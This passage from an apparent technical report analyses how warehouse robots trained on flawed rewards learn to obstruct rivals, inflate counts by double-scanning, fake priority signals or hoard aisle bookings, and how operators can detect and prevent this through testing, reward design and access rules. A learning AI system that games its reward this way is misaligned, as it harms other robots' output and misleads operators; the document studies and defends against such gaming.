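In this invented result, one policy never discovered parking even though the score rewarded it. An operator who had trained a single policy under the new score and measured 54 couldn't have ruled out that it, too, had missed parking by chance. More hours of measurement wouldn't rule this out, because they would only measure the same policy more precisely.

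A stricter check is to vary the strength of the incentive. Parking raises robot 1's score only when the weight λ on robot 2's picks is above one third. If the interference is aimed, policies trained with λ = 0.5 should park often and those trained with λ = 0.2 rarely. If both groups park equally often, the relative score is probably not the reason they park.

If a robot runs a fixed program and doesn't learn, the operator can repeat the process used to select that program. For example, if the operator originally chose the best of 20 candidate programs by rank, they could choose again by performance in separate aisles and see whether the obstructive program still wins. When robot 1 belongs to another company, the operator may be unable to retrain it or repeat the selection. The test can then show that robot 1's policy reduces robot 2's output by about 15 picks an hour, but not why.

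### Why an ordinary A/B comparison fails

Companies often test new software by installing it on some units and comparing them with units that keep the old version. This A/B comparison assumes that each unit's result depends only on its own software, which isn't true of robots in a shared aisle. Statisticians call this problem interference between units, and it arises whether or not anyone intends harm.

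Suppose a software update makes a robot park across the aisle. Using the same costs as before, the results are:

| Software on robot 1 | Software on robot 2 | Robot 1's picks | Robot 2's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 54 | 54 |
| New | Old | 49 | 39 |
| New | New | 34 | 34 |

When only robot 1 has the update, the A/B comparison shows the new software 10 picks ahead. The operator then installs it on both robots, and each drops to 34 picks, from 54 when both ran the old software. A robot loses 5 picks when the update runs on it and another 15 when the update runs on its neighbour, for a total loss of 20. The A/B comparison leaves out the picks the updated robot would lose if its neighbour were also updated, and the neighbour's own losses make the new software look better. Testing on more robots won't correct this if both versions still share the same aisles.

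An operator can avoid the problem by switching the whole aisle between versions. Both robots run the same software in two-hour blocks, some with the old version and some with the new, in random order. Comparing the two kinds of block gives the true effect, 54 against 34. The three-run test can use the same design, with robot 2 working beside the neutral partner in some blocks and beside robot 1 in others. Spreading both conditions over busy and quiet times keeps changes in workload from distorting the result.

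One block can affect the next. Robots may begin a block with low batteries, misplaced crates or a queue at the conveyor. Resetting the aisle between blocks removes some of these effects, and leaving the first 15 minutes of each block out of the analysis reduces the rest. Learned habits last longer. If robot 2 has learned to avoid the aisle from working beside robot 1, it might make 39 picks beside robot 1 but only 45 beside the neutral partner, so the operator would measure a loss of 6 picks instead of 15. Restoring robot 2's original software before each block prevents this.

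The operator can also assign each whole aisle to one version, so that robots running different versions never meet. This avoids carry-over, but the aisles may differ from one another, so the operator needs several for each version.

### How many hours the test needs

Picks vary from hour to hour even when nothing changes. The number of hours needed depends on this variation and on the smallest loss that the operator wants to detect. A standard approximation for the hours needed in each condition is

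n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where:

- σ is the standard deviation of picks from hour to hour;
- δ is the drop in picks per hour to detect;
- 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none;
- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ if it is real.

If σ is 6 picks, the formula comes to about 565/δ².

| Drop in picks per hour | Hours in each condition |
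|---|---|
| 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 63 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as long. The formula underestimates the time needed when samples are very small. A t-test accounts for this and needs four hours per condition to detect a drop of 15 picks.

Detecting a loss takes less time than measuring it precisely. After three hours in each condition, a measured loss of 15 picks has a margin of error of almost 10 picks either way. After 16 hours, the margin is about 4. An operator who wants to divide robot 2's loss between congestion and robot 1's policy therefore needs the longer test, even though the policy's effect is large.

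The formula also treats every hour as independent, but hours close together usually aren't, since a late delivery may slow the aisle for a whole morning. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of hours in a block and r is the correlation between hours in the same block. With four-hour blocks and a correlation of 0.2, the 63 hours become about 101. Shorter blocks reduce the correction, but the operator loses more time to resets.

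### Logs and replays for a running fleet

An operator who can't stop a fleet for a controlled test can investigate afterwards using good logs, as long as all the robots record against the same clock.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every robot's position and speed | Who was in whose way, and for how long |
| Each robot's current job and its reason for stopping | Whether a parked robot had work to do there |
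| Commands alongside actual movement | Whether a fault kept a robot from moving |
| Contacts and avoidance manoeuvres | Where robots clash |
| Items credited to each robot and items that reach the packing station | Whether a robot lost output or only credit |
| Software version, reward formula and training settings | What the operator would need for retraining |

Goldberg and Matarić logged each robot's position about every three seconds, the place of each collision and which part of the control program was active. Zhang and colleagues detected stalls by adding up the sizes of all the virtual forces on an arm and subtracting the size of the combined force. If the target pulls with 10 newtons and the other arm pushes back with 10, the sizes add up to 20 and the combined force is zero, so the result is 20. An idle arm with no forces on it has a result of zero. Logging this number would distinguish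 a stalled arm that was trying to move from one that had nothing to do.

If the logs are detailed enough, the operator can replay an incident in simulation and change one robot's action. Suppose robot 1 parked in an aisle at 14:05. The operator loads the state of the aisle at that time and simulates the next hour twice, once with robot 1 parking and once with it going on to its next job. In both runs, robot 2 uses its real software, so it can react to robot 1, and the same orders arrive at the same times. If robot 2 makes 39 picks when robot 1 parks and 54 when it doesn't, the estimated loss from the parking is 15 picks.

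The replay with nothing changed should roughly match what happened in the real aisle. If it gives 45 picks when robot 2 actually made 39, the simulator is missing part of the loss. This can be a large problem. The craft robots finished far fewer matches when their policies moved from one simulator to another.

The measured effect also depends on what robot 1 does instead of parking. Driving on to the next shelf might save robot 2 all 15 picks, while waiting at the entrance to the aisle might save it only 8. The operator should choose the replacement action before seeing the results, and it should be one that robot 1 could have taken with the information it had. Long replays are less reliable than short ones because small errors build up as the robots react to one another.

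### Dividing the blame among several robots

Removing one robot's action at a time can give misleading results when several robots are involved. Suppose robots 1 and 3 both park in the aisle and robot 2 loses 15 picks. If robot 2 could have squeezed past either one alone, removing either robot's parking restores all 15 picks, so the method attributes 15 lost picks to each robot, or 30 in total. If each robot blocks the whole aisle by itself, removing only one restores nothing, so the method attributes no loss to either.

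The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives the robots shares that add up to the total loss. The operator starts with neither robot parking, then adds each robot's parking in turn and notes how much the loss grows at each step. A robot's share is its average contribution over all possible orders.

| Loss if only robot 1 parks | Loss if only robot 3 parks | Loss if both park | Picks saved by removing robot 1, robot 3 | Shapley shares of robot 1, robot 3 |
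|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 15, 15 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0, 0 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 9, 12 | 6, 9 |

In the bottom row, robot 1 adds 3 picks to the loss if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, for an average of 6. Joint losses like this are realistic, since Aina and colleagues found that jams of three robots took much longer to clear than collisions between two.

The method requires a simulated result for every combination of robots, which means 1,024 results for ten robots and more than a million for 20. Simulating only a random sample of the possible orders still gives a good estimate. The simulator's errors and the choice of replacement action affect every share, so it is better to report a range than a single figure.

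A robot's share of the loss doesn't show whether its interference was aimed. A robot with a jammed wheel receives the same share as one that learned to park because the score rewarded it. A robot may also receive a share for an action it had no reason to avoid, for example if robot 3 parked out of sight of robot 1 and only the combination caused harm. An operator can use the shares to choose which robots' behaviour to change first, but deciding whether the behaviour was aimed still requires retraining.

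### False accusations and missed cases

A robot that isn't targeting another can still look aggressive because of its settings. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one arm tried to hold its position while a second arm placed blocks. They gave the second arm a stronger pull towards its targets and no push away from the first, so the first arm kept retreating. A robot with settings like these will win every encounter without having learned anything about the other robot. Traffic rules can have the same effect. In Moraes and colleagues' simulation, robot 2 did all the waiting because the rule was that robot 1 always goes first.

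Searching a whole fleet for culprits also produces false alarms. Twenty robots form 380 pairs of suspect and victim. If no robot affects any other and the operator tests every pair at the 5% level, about 19 pairs will show a difference by chance, and in roughly half of those the suspect will appear to lower the victim's score. The operator can retest the flagged pairs with new data. Requiring stronger evidence for each pair also reduces false alarms, but it makes small losses harder to detect.

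The evidence needed also depends on what the operator plans to do. Telling a parked robot to move takes little effort and is sensible even if the robot is only there because its wheel is jammed. Retiring a policy or accusing another company of sabotage should wait for repeated runs and, where possible, retraining.

Tests can also miss real interference. A robot may obstruct only certain rivals, or only on nights when orders run short, and a test under other conditions will not detect it. Harm spread over many robots is hard to detect too. If robot 1 lowers the output of each of five rivals by 3 picks an hour, testing one rival takes 63 hours in each condition. Testing the combined output of all five takes about 13 hours if their results vary independently, because the total loss grows faster than the random variation as rivals are added.

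A bad baseline can hide harm. If robot 2 learned to avoid the aisle before the test began, it may make only 45 picks even when alone, so its losses when working beside robot 1 will look small. The operator can check for this by keeping a solo result from before the robots first worked together, along with a copy of robot 2's software from that time.

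## Choosing rewards for robots that should cooperate

If one company owns both robots in the aisle, it can set both rewards, and it wants a high combined total. Rewarding each robot for its own picks discourages parking when jobs are plentiful but can encourage it when they are scarce. For example, if robot 1 takes over 80% of the 15 jobs robot 2 loses (ρ = 0.8), robot 1's rate rises from 54 to 61 items an hour, while the aisle's total falls from 108 to 100.

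The owner can prevent this by making robot 1's reward depend on what happens to robot 2. The table shows how parking changes robot 1's reward under several schemes.

| Robot 1's reward | Plentiful jobs | Scarce jobs (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Own picks | −5 | +7 |
| Own picks plus 0.3 × robot 2's | −9.5 | +2.5 |
| Own picks plus 0.5 × robot 2's | −12.5 | −0.5 |
| Team reward | −20 | −8 |
| Difference reward | −20 | −8 |

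### Team reward

Under a team reward, every robot receives the same number, the combined result:

rewardᵢ = G = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N

where xᵢ is robot i's picks and N is the number of robots. Parking changes G by −c − (1 − ρ)h. This is always negative, because parking has some cost c and robot 1 can't pick up more jobs than robot 2 loses. Blocking therefore never pays, however scarce jobs are.

The drawback is that a robot's own effect is hard to detect in the total. Suppose each robot's picks vary independently from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 6, and robot 1 tries a new route that gains it 3 picks an hour. By the approximation used earlier for test lengths, detecting the gain would take about 63 hours on each route using robot 1's own picks, about 125 using the total for two robots, and about 1,250 using the total for 20. A learning robot doesn't run a statistical test, but the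 same random variation slows its learning.

Idleness is also easy to miss. Suppose 20 robots work in pairs in ten aisles and make 1,080 picks an hour in total. If one robot stops working and keeps out of the way, its partner makes 60 picks an hour and the total falls by 48, or about 4%. The idle robot still receives a reward of 1,032. Robotics researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

A team reward also requires every robot to know the team's total. Wolpert and Tumer (2002) point out in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* that a team reward for the routers in a large network would require sending each router the whole network's throughput at every step. A warehouse server can easily send out a total, but robots without a reliable connection may not receive it in time to learn from it.

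### The difference reward

A difference reward pays each robot for what it adds to the team:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G₋ᵢ is the result the team would have had without robot i. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called an early version the "wonderful life" reward.

Without robot 1, robot 2 makes 60 picks an hour. Robot 1's reward is therefore 108 − 60 = 48 when it works normally and 88 − 60 = 28 when it parks. Parking lowers its reward by all 20 lost picks, although only 5 of them are its own. Its normal reward is 48 rather than 54 because the congestion it causes reduces robot 2's output by six picks. A robot that sits idle out of the way receives 60 − 60 = 0, so idleness also shows up in the reward.

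A gain in this reward is always a gain for the team, as long as the other robots keep behaving the same way. G₋ᵢ describes a situation without robot i, so nothing robot i does can change it. If robot i switches from action a to action a′, G₋ᵢ cancels out:

Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = G(a′) − G(a)

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* extends this to any reward equal to the team's result minus something the agent can't affect. For example, the owner could subtract the team's result with a neutral partner in robot 1's place. That baseline would be 108, so robot 1 would receive 0 for normal work and −20 for parking, which is still a difference of 20.

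The team reward has the same property, since it subtracts a baseline of zero. Subtracting a good baseline also removes much of the random variation. If a late delivery slows robot 2, both G and G₋ᵢ fall, so most of the effect cancels. Picks in aisles that robot 1 never enters cancel completely, so the owner can calculate robot 1's reward from that robot's aisle alone.

An early simulation shows how much the difference reward can speed up learning. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents repeatedly chose which night of the week to go to a bar, and the group's result depended on how many came each night. Agents reached the best result with both the team reward and the difference reward. When only one night counted, the team reward took 1,250 simulated weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, it took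 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Another reward divided the group's result among the agents. This could give all of them a reason to choose the same night, which would shrink the amount to be divided.

The guarantee covers one robot changing its behaviour at a time, so a team can still get stuck in a worse arrangement. Suppose the robots in the aisle deliver 108 items when both keep right, 104 when both keep left and 90 when they disagree. If both have learned to keep left, either one would lower its own reward by switching alone, whether it is trained on the difference reward or the team reward.

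The difference reward also gives robot 1 little guidance when there is hardly any work. If 50 orders arrive each hour and either robot could fill all of them, the team delivers 50 items with or without robot 1. Robot 1's reward is then zero whether it works, idles or blocks robot 2, and it has no incentive to keep the aisle clear. The owner may then want to add a small penalty for standing in a passage, so that robot 1 doesn't have a habit of parking there when orders pick up.

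### Estimating the team's result without a robot

The most direct way to find G₋ᵢ is to run the aisle without robot 1, as in the solo baseline. For a large team, this requires a separate set of runs for each robot, and the owner has to repeat them as the policies change. Most designers therefore estimate G₋ᵢ instead.

Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, rejects the simplifying assumption that the other robots would have achieved the same without robot 1, because robots have physical bodies and affect others just by being there. Under this assumption, robot 1's reward is only its own picks, 108 − 54 = 54 for normal work and 88 − 39 = 49 for parking. When jobs are scarce, parking earns it 100 − 39 = 61, so blocking again brings the higher reward.

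An error in the estimate does no harm if it is the same whatever robot 1 does. If the owner puts robot 2's solo result at 50 instead of 60, robot 1 receives 58 for working and 38 for parking, so parking still lowers its reward by 20. An error can do harm when the estimate changes with robot 1's behaviour, as in the shortcut.

A simulator can supply the estimate. Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots*, did this for tiny robots that had to push a rod together. After each ten-second action, a computer went back to the previous state, removed one robot and simulated the same ten seconds. In slightly simplified notation, the robot's reward was

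rewardᵢ = k(P − P̂₋ᵢ × P/P̂)

where:

- P is the team's measured progress during the action;
- P̂ is the progress the simulator predicts with every robot present;
- P̂₋ᵢ is the progress it predicts without robot i;
- k is a constant that keeps the rewards in a convenient range.

The factor P/P̂ corrects for a simulator that is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose a warehouse simulator predicts 120 picks for both robots and 66 for robot 2 alone, when the real total is 108. Multiplying 66 by 108/120 gives 59.4, close to the 60 picks robot 2 would really make alone. With k = 1, robot 1's reward is 108 − 59.4 = 48.6.

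The correction works less well if the simulator leaves out the obstruction. Suppose that when robot 1 parks, the simulator still predicts 120 picks but the real total is 88. The corrected baseline falls to 48.4 and robot 1's reward to 39.6, so parking lowers its reward by only 9 instead of 20. The operator should check that the simulator reproduces known cases of blocking before using it to set rewards.

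Short simulations also need a measure of progress that changes quickly. Heuthe and colleagues used the rod's rotation, or how much closer it had come to its target. A warehouse robot may not complete a pick in ten seconds even if no other robot is in its way, so the owner could count movement towards the next shelf instead.

Robots with no simulator and no communication can use time. Kaminka divides a robot's day into stages, each of which starts with a conflict such as an impending collision. The robot spends some time resolving the conflict and then works undisturbed until the next one. In slightly changed notation, the reward for a stage is

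reward = bW − aC − (n − 1)(a + b)C̄

where:

- W is the time the robot spends working;
- C is the time it spends resolving the conflict;
- n is the number of robots nearby, including itself;
- C̄ is its own average time per conflict, which stands in for the time its neighbours lose;
- b is the value of a second's work and a is the cost of a second's conflict.

The last term assumes that no conflict would have occurred without this robot. Each neighbour would then have worked during the time it spent on the conflict, gaining b per second instead of losing a.

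Estimating a neighbour's losses from the robot's own time is risky when one robot pushes through and the other has to back off. The invented figures below are for two robots in a 30-second stage, with a and b both equal to 1, and assume that robot 1 has behaved the same way for some time.

| Robot 1 | Its own conflict time | Robot 2's conflict time | Reward for own time only | Reward using robot 2's real loss | Reward using robot 1's estimate |
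|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| Pushes through | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 26 | 6 | 22 |

If robot 1's reward counts robot 2's real loss, robot 1 earns more by giving way, which is also better for the team. Robot 1 earns more by pushing if the reward uses its own estimate of that loss, because it escapes quickly and the estimate is calculated as if robot 2 did too. An owner who can collect conflict times from both robots' logs should use those times instead of the estimate.

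Both the team reward and the difference reward also fail if the recorded total is wrong. Suppose robot 1 learns to scan ten items twice and gives up five picks to do so. The aisle delivers 103 items, but the scanner records 113, so both rewards rise by 5. Taking the total from the packing station would remove this incentive.

### Giving weight to the other robot's picks

An owner can also reward each robot for its own picks plus a fraction of everyone else's:

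rewardᵢ = xᵢ + μ × (the sum of the other robots' picks)

The weight μ works like the λ of a relative score with the sign reversed. Parking changes robot 1's reward by −c + ρh − μh, so blocking loses points when

μ > ρ − c/h

With ρ = 0.8, robot 1 gains seven picks by parking and robot 2 loses fifteen, so μ must be greater than 7/15, or about 0.47.

As with relative scores, the safe values of μ depend on the harmful act that leaves robot 1 best off for each pick robot 2 loses. If robot 1 could give up one pick and take the credit for 15 of robot 2's, it would gain 14, and μ would have to exceed 14/15. An owner who can't list all such acts can set μ to 1, which turns the formula into a team reward. A smaller μ reduces the random variation in robot 1's reward. At μ = 0.5, robot 2's picks add a quarter as much variance as they do under the team reward.

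The weight μ also determines how readily a robot gives way. If robot 1 loses one pick by waiting at the entrance and saves robot 2 four, waiting raises robot 1's reward when μ is above 1/4. When μ is above 1, robot 1 can be rewarded for waiting even if the two robots make fewer picks in total. With μ = 2, it would give up ten picks to save robot 2 six, and the aisle would deliver four fewer items.

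In a larger team, using the average of the other robots' picks instead of their sum weakens the protection against blocking. Suppose robot 1 shares a floor with five others and gains seven picks by blocking one of them, which loses 15. With the average, robot 1's reward changes by 7 − 15μ/5, so it rises by four even when μ is 1. With the sum, blocking still lowers the reward once μ exceeds 0.47. To limit random variation, the owner can include only the robots that share robot 1's aisle.

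Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight people give to their own and another person's results. They often express it as an angle φ:

value = cos φ × own result + sin φ × other's result

Dividing by cos φ gives the reward above, with μ = tan φ. At 0°, only the robot's own picks count. At 45°, both robots' picks count equally, as in a team reward, and at −45° the robot is rewarded for its own picks minus the other robot's. A μ of 0.47 corresponds to about 25°. The angle alone doesn't determine whether a robot gains by blocking, because that also depends on how scarce jobs are and how much the robot gives up to block.

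The owner should build this weight into each robot's reward rather than let robots send one another incentives, because the PIMbot attacks exploited that channel.

### Experiments with individual and shared rewards

Heuthe and colleagues tested difference rewards on real robots. Each was a silica sphere six thousandths of a millimetre wide that a laser propelled through liquid, and it could move forward, turn or stay still. Training on the real apparatus, groups of 30 to 35 learned to turn a rod that was too large for one robot to move effectively. The rod hardly turned during the first 20 rounds of training, and its speed levelled off after about 40.

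For the harder task of moving the rod to a target, the robots trained in simulation and then succeeded in more than 90% of real attempts. They all received a bonus of 500 when the rod arrived, so their reward combined individual and shared credit. Heuthe and colleagues report that robots learned faster and performed better in the end with difference rewards than with a team reward. Difference rewards also outperformed a hand-designed reward for the turning force each robot applied, which had led to a biased strategy.

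Assigning credit well during training didn't prevent crowding later. When Heuthe and colleagues put more than twice the original number of robots around the rod, performance fell because the robots packed together and blocked those pushing it. In simulations where larger groups trained together, performance kept improving with group size. An owner who adds robots to a trained fleet may need to retrain it, even if the reward is sound.

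Kaminka's group at Bar-Ilan University has tested time-based rewards in robots that collect objects. In their early work, each robot tried to reduce the share of time it spent on conflicts. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* explains how this can hurt the group at the collection point. Robots arriving with items should back off to let others out, but they lose time by doing so, so they learn to push in. The aligned version of the reward adds an estimate of the time that other robots lose.

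The aligned reward didn't always do better than the selfish one. The paper tested several estimates of it in a simulated warehouse created by engineers at Kiva Systems, the warehouse automation company Amazon bought. The robots learned whether to make a short or a long evasive move. With a standard learning method, the selfish reward gave the best results. With a method that gave more weight to longer intervals between conflicts, the best results came from an aligned reward that estimated others' losses from the move with the lowest average conflict time. The choice of estimate and learning method mattered as much as whether the reward was aligned in theory.

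Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, also found that results depended on the learner. They simulated 4 to 36 robots with eight sensors each, let them learn for 12 simulated hours and counted the items they collected in the next 20 minutes. One learner stored an entry for each of the 256 combinations of sensor readings, while the other used eight small learners, one per sensor, with 16 entries in all.

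When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced the aligned reward with the selfish one, the learner with 256 entries did much worse over their 20 repetitions. The modular learner did about as well as before, and they have no explanation for this. An owner who tests only one learning method could therefore conclude that alignment is essential or that it makes no difference, depending on the method.

The advantage over simple rules is also uncertain. Kaminka's review of 15 years of experiments reports that this approach consistently outperformed hand-tuned collision avoidance. But in one test, four real robots did best when they all made the same short evasive move. With eight robots, mixtures of short and long moves did best. In Shtossel and Kaminka's simulations, all the methods performed about equally with up to 12 robots in the main arena, and the modular learner fell behind a fixed avoidance rule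 with two collection points.

These studies measured the group's output but not how often one robot obstructed another. They support using aligned rewards to raise the group's total output, but the claim that such rewards remove the incentive to block others rests mainly on the formulas.

Shared rewards may also teach agents to help one another in ways the operator didn't authorise, though this is still a hypothesis.

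### Keeping later decisions in line with the reward

A team reward can lose its effect if the owner later judges the robots individually. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, modelled a similar problem in which two people work on one project and the owner can see only whether it succeeds. Each worker can make the other's job easier or harder without giving anything up. If the owner fixes both payments in advance, each worker helps the other as much as possible, because both earn more when the project is likely to succeed.

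The result reverses if the owner sets the payments after the workers have chosen whether to help. The owner then offers more to the worker with the lower cost of effort, so each worker can gain by raising the other's cost. In one version of the formula, where the cost of effort rises with its fourth power, doubling a colleague's costs raises a worker's share of the pay on offer from 50% to about 59%, while the total stays the same. Promising equal pay removes this incentive, even if the owner decides the amount later.

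The same problem arises when an owner trains robots on their combined total and then copies the policy of whichever robot made more picks, because this favours robots that hold others back. An owner who uses a team reward should also select whole teams by their combined results, or compare individual robots by their contribution to the total.

### Which reward to use

The right reward depends on what the owner can measure, how many robots share the space and whether they compete for jobs. Robots learn most easily when each is rewarded for its own picks, but this doesn't reward them for giving way. An owner who wants them to do so may prefer one of the other rewards, even when jobs are plentiful.

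| What the owner can measure | Team size | Jobs | Recommended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's picks | Any | Always plentiful | Own picks, with no ranking or relative term |
| Each robot's picks | Small | Sometimes scarce | Own picks plus μ × the sum of the others', with μ above ρ − c/h for the cheapest harmful act |
| A reliable total, but not each robot's contribution | Small | Any | Team reward |
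| A reliable total for each aisle, but no good simulator | Large | Sometimes scarce | Team reward for the robots in each aisle |
| A reliable total, plus a tested simulator or runs without each robot | Any, with the most benefit in large teams | Any, except when one robot could do all the work | Difference reward |
| Only working and conflict times | Large | Any | Time-based aligned reward, after checking that it raises the real total |

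## Setting and enforcing rules where robots compete or have different owners

Suppose the two robots in the aisle belong to different companies. Each company trains its own robot, so the building operator can't change either robot's reward and may not know what it is. The operator still controls the floor, the right to enter the aisle, the official count and the penalties.

### Separate lanes and time slots

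If each robot has its own lane, neither can park in the other's way. Each then makes 60 picks an hour, as it does alone, and the two together deliver 120 items an hour instead of 108. The second lane takes floor space, and trips may get longer, so the operator gains only if each robot still makes more than 54 picks an hour. Lanes also have to meet somewhere, usually at the conveyor or the charger, and robots can still obstruct each other there.

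Time slots need no extra floor space, but they can reduce output more than the obstruction they prevent. If the robots take equal turns alone in the aisle, each working at 60 items an hour, together they pick 60 items an hour. Without turns, they pick 88 when one robot parks and 68 when both do. Long slots therefore make sense only if each robot has useful work elsewhere during the other's turn. Otherwise, the operator can limit turns to the narrowest stretch of the aisle, for the few seconds a robot needs to pass through.

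### Reservations and their abuse

In a reservation scheme, a robot requests a stretch of floor from a traffic controller. The controller grants it to one robot at a time, and the others wait. This keeps two robots from meeting head-on where neither can pass.

It also lets a robot obstruct another while losing fewer of its own picks. Suppose robot 1 books the aisle for 17 minutes of each hour but works somewhere else during that time. Robot 2 loses about 15 picks, as many as when robot 1 parks, but robot 1 loses perhaps one pick instead of five. The break-even ratio c/h falls from 1/3 to 1/15. If robot 1's score is its own picks minus robot 2's, the empty booking raises that score by 14.

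A charge for every booked minute would penalize honest robots almost as much as dishonest ones. To cancel a gain of 14 picks over 17 minutes, the charge would have to be more than 0.8 picks a minute. A robot that actually works in the aisle makes about one pick a minute, so the charge would cancel over four-fifths of its picks there.

A deposit is more precise, because the operator can return it for the minutes a robot spends working in the aisle. Robot 1 could still enter and dawdle to get its deposit back, but it would lose about as much as it would by parking. The deposit therefore prevents Robot 1 from causing an obstruction at little loss to itself, but doesn't prevent the original form of obstruction.

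If a booking expires when the robot hasn't entered within a minute, an unused booking leaves the aisle empty for one minute instead of 17. Robot 1 could book again at once, so the operator also needs to limit repeat bookings. With a strict time limit, though, a robot that arrives late through no fault of its own loses its turn, and a rival could deliberately delay it just outside the entrance.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, suggest two other ways to share scarce resources such as charging stations, but they haven't tested either. In one, a robot stakes some of its reputation to claim a resource and loses the stake if it is found to have hoarded the resource. This requires a way to tell hoarding from need, which Zakir and colleagues point out would differ for each resource. For example, a robot that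 stays docked with a full battery is easier to judge than one that waits in the aisle for a late crate.

The other suggestion is an auction, in which the highest bidder gets the resource. This can fail if the operator scores robots relative to each other. Suppose the robots bid for a 15-minute turn alone in the aisle, in which robot 1 would make 15 picks and a slower robot 2 would make 8. If each robot's score is its own picks, the turn is worth 15 to robot 1 and 8 to robot 2, and the faster robot should win. If the score is own picks minus the rival's, robot 1 gets +15 by winning and −8 by losing, while robot 2 gets +8 by winning and −15 by losing. Winning rather than losing is then worth 23 to each robot, so both would bid the same, and the bids would no longer show which robot could make better use of the turn.

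### Priority rules

A priority rule decides which robot goes first when two need the same space. A fixed order is hard to manipulate but can be very inefficient. When Moraes and colleagues always let robot 1 go first in a narrow aisle, the robots never came into conflict, but every trial timed out after about 55 seconds.

The more successful system's formula gives higher priority to a robot that carries a load, has an urgent job or is close to the shared space. If the robots had different owners, each owner would have a reason to make its robots fake all three. In the simulation, the position of a robot's arm indicates whether it is loaded, so an empty robot could hold its arm in the carrying position to go first. It could also stay near the entrance to count as close.

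The operator can prevent some false reports by taking loads and deadlines from the warehouse's order system instead of from the robots. Choosing at random which robot goes first makes false reports useless, but an urgent delivery sometimes has to wait while an empty robot passes.

### What standards for mixed fleets coordinate

Robots from different manufacturers need a common way to ask for access. VDA 5050, a voluntary German specification, provides one for mobile robots that communicate with a central controller. The German car industry's association, VDA, sets out version 3.0 in *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). According to its press release (VDA, 2026), this is the first version to take account of robots that plan their own routes.

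A site can mark an aisle as a release zone, which robots may enter only with the controller's permission. The controller can grant, queue or reject a request, and it can revoke an earlier grant. It can also give a grant an expiry time and extend it later. Other zones make an aisle one-way, limit speed or influence the choice of route. A "penalty" zone, for instance, makes robots less likely to plan a route through it but imposes no fine.

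A robot may remain in the aisle after its permission to be there expires. The site chooses whether the robot should then stop, continue or leave. If the site hasn't chosen, the robot should stop and report an error, which leaves it standing in the aisle. A robot that continues may also end up waiting in the aisle if its order ends there. Leaving is usually the best setting for an aisle that rivals share.

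Revoking permission has a similar weakness, because the controller must treat a revoked grant as valid until the robot confirms the change. This keeps the controller from sending a second robot into an occupied aisle, but a robot that never confirms can keep the aisle closed. The operator therefore needs an independent sensor to show whether the aisle is empty, and staff who can move a robot that stays there.

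VDA doesn't cover traffic management logic, including priorities, congestion and deadlock resolution, so each site decides its own charges and booking limits. It also doesn't cover safety requirements or cybersecurity. The zone rules define how robots request space, but they include no check on whether a robot needs it. According to The Robot Report, robots can now send their planned routes to the controller. This helps the controller anticipate conflicts, as long as the robots follow those routes.

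The MassRobotics interoperability standard requires less of robots. Choi, who works for the navigation company BlueBotics, says that version 1.0, released in 2021, lets robots share their position, destination, speed and whether they are active. It doesn't manage fleets, steer robots or keep them safe, and the working group decided not to cover shared chargers. In 2022, the group was planning a second version to keep too many robots from taking the same route at once. Logistics Viewpoints describes a proposed design for that version, with a central facilitator passing messages between robots and fleet managers.

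Shared positions can help an operator work out which robot blocked the other, although each robot reports its own position. Sharing destinations could also help a hostile robot reach its rival's destination before the rival does.

An international standard, ISO 21423, followed in 2026. It covers communication between industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers and other equipment, such as lifts and automatic doors (ISO, 2026). It applies to workplaces that restrict public access, so it wouldn't cover pavements. The Interoperability Special Interest Group's *Discussion on ISO draft on mobile robot interoperability* (2025) announced that the group, made up of open-source robot software developers, would try to align its work with the standard.

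Common message formats make mixed fleets practical. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* describes a demonstration in Dortmund in April 2024, where eight robots from different manufacturers moved around a 500-square-metre test field. But the participants were showing that their products could work together, and none stood to gain by slowing the others down. A robot that did stand to gain could book an aisle it didn't need while still sending every message in the correct format.

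### City rules for delivery robots

Some cities have only one delivery-robot company. Next City reports that Coco is the only operator in Santa Monica, with 50 to 100 robots, and that Robot.com is the only one in Washington, D.C. A single operator can set the rewards of all the robots, and none of them has to compete with a rival company's. But the robots can still get in one another's way, and the city gives up competition between companies.

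Two robot companies, Serve and Coco, operate in West Hollywood. Under the city's contract, they pay annual fees, plus penalties if they break disability-access rules or leave the permitted area. They also give the city $4 in advertising revenue per robot per day. This flat daily payment might discourage a company from putting out robots it hardly uses, but it is the same whether a robot gives way to others or blocks them.

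The rules that Next City describes don't cover robots that obstruct one another. But more cities now require companies to share data on where their robots operate, and a city could use detailed location records to investigate a stand-off. The city would still need a rule about which robot should have backed out.

### Scoring by a neutral party

The operator should count the results itself, for example at the packing station, rather than rely on the robots' reports, because under VDA 5050 each robot determines when it has reached a point on its route. The operator can also choose a score that gives competing companies less to gain from obstructing each other's robots.

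If jobs are scarce, the operator could give each robot its own list in advance. Jobs that robot 2 doesn't finish then stay on its list, so ρ, the share that passes to robot 1, is zero. If robot 1 is scored on its own picks, it loses five points by parking and gains nothing. But some orders will wait even when the other robot is free. The operator could send urgent ones to robot 1 without counting them in its score, but robot 1's owner would then have little reason to do them well.

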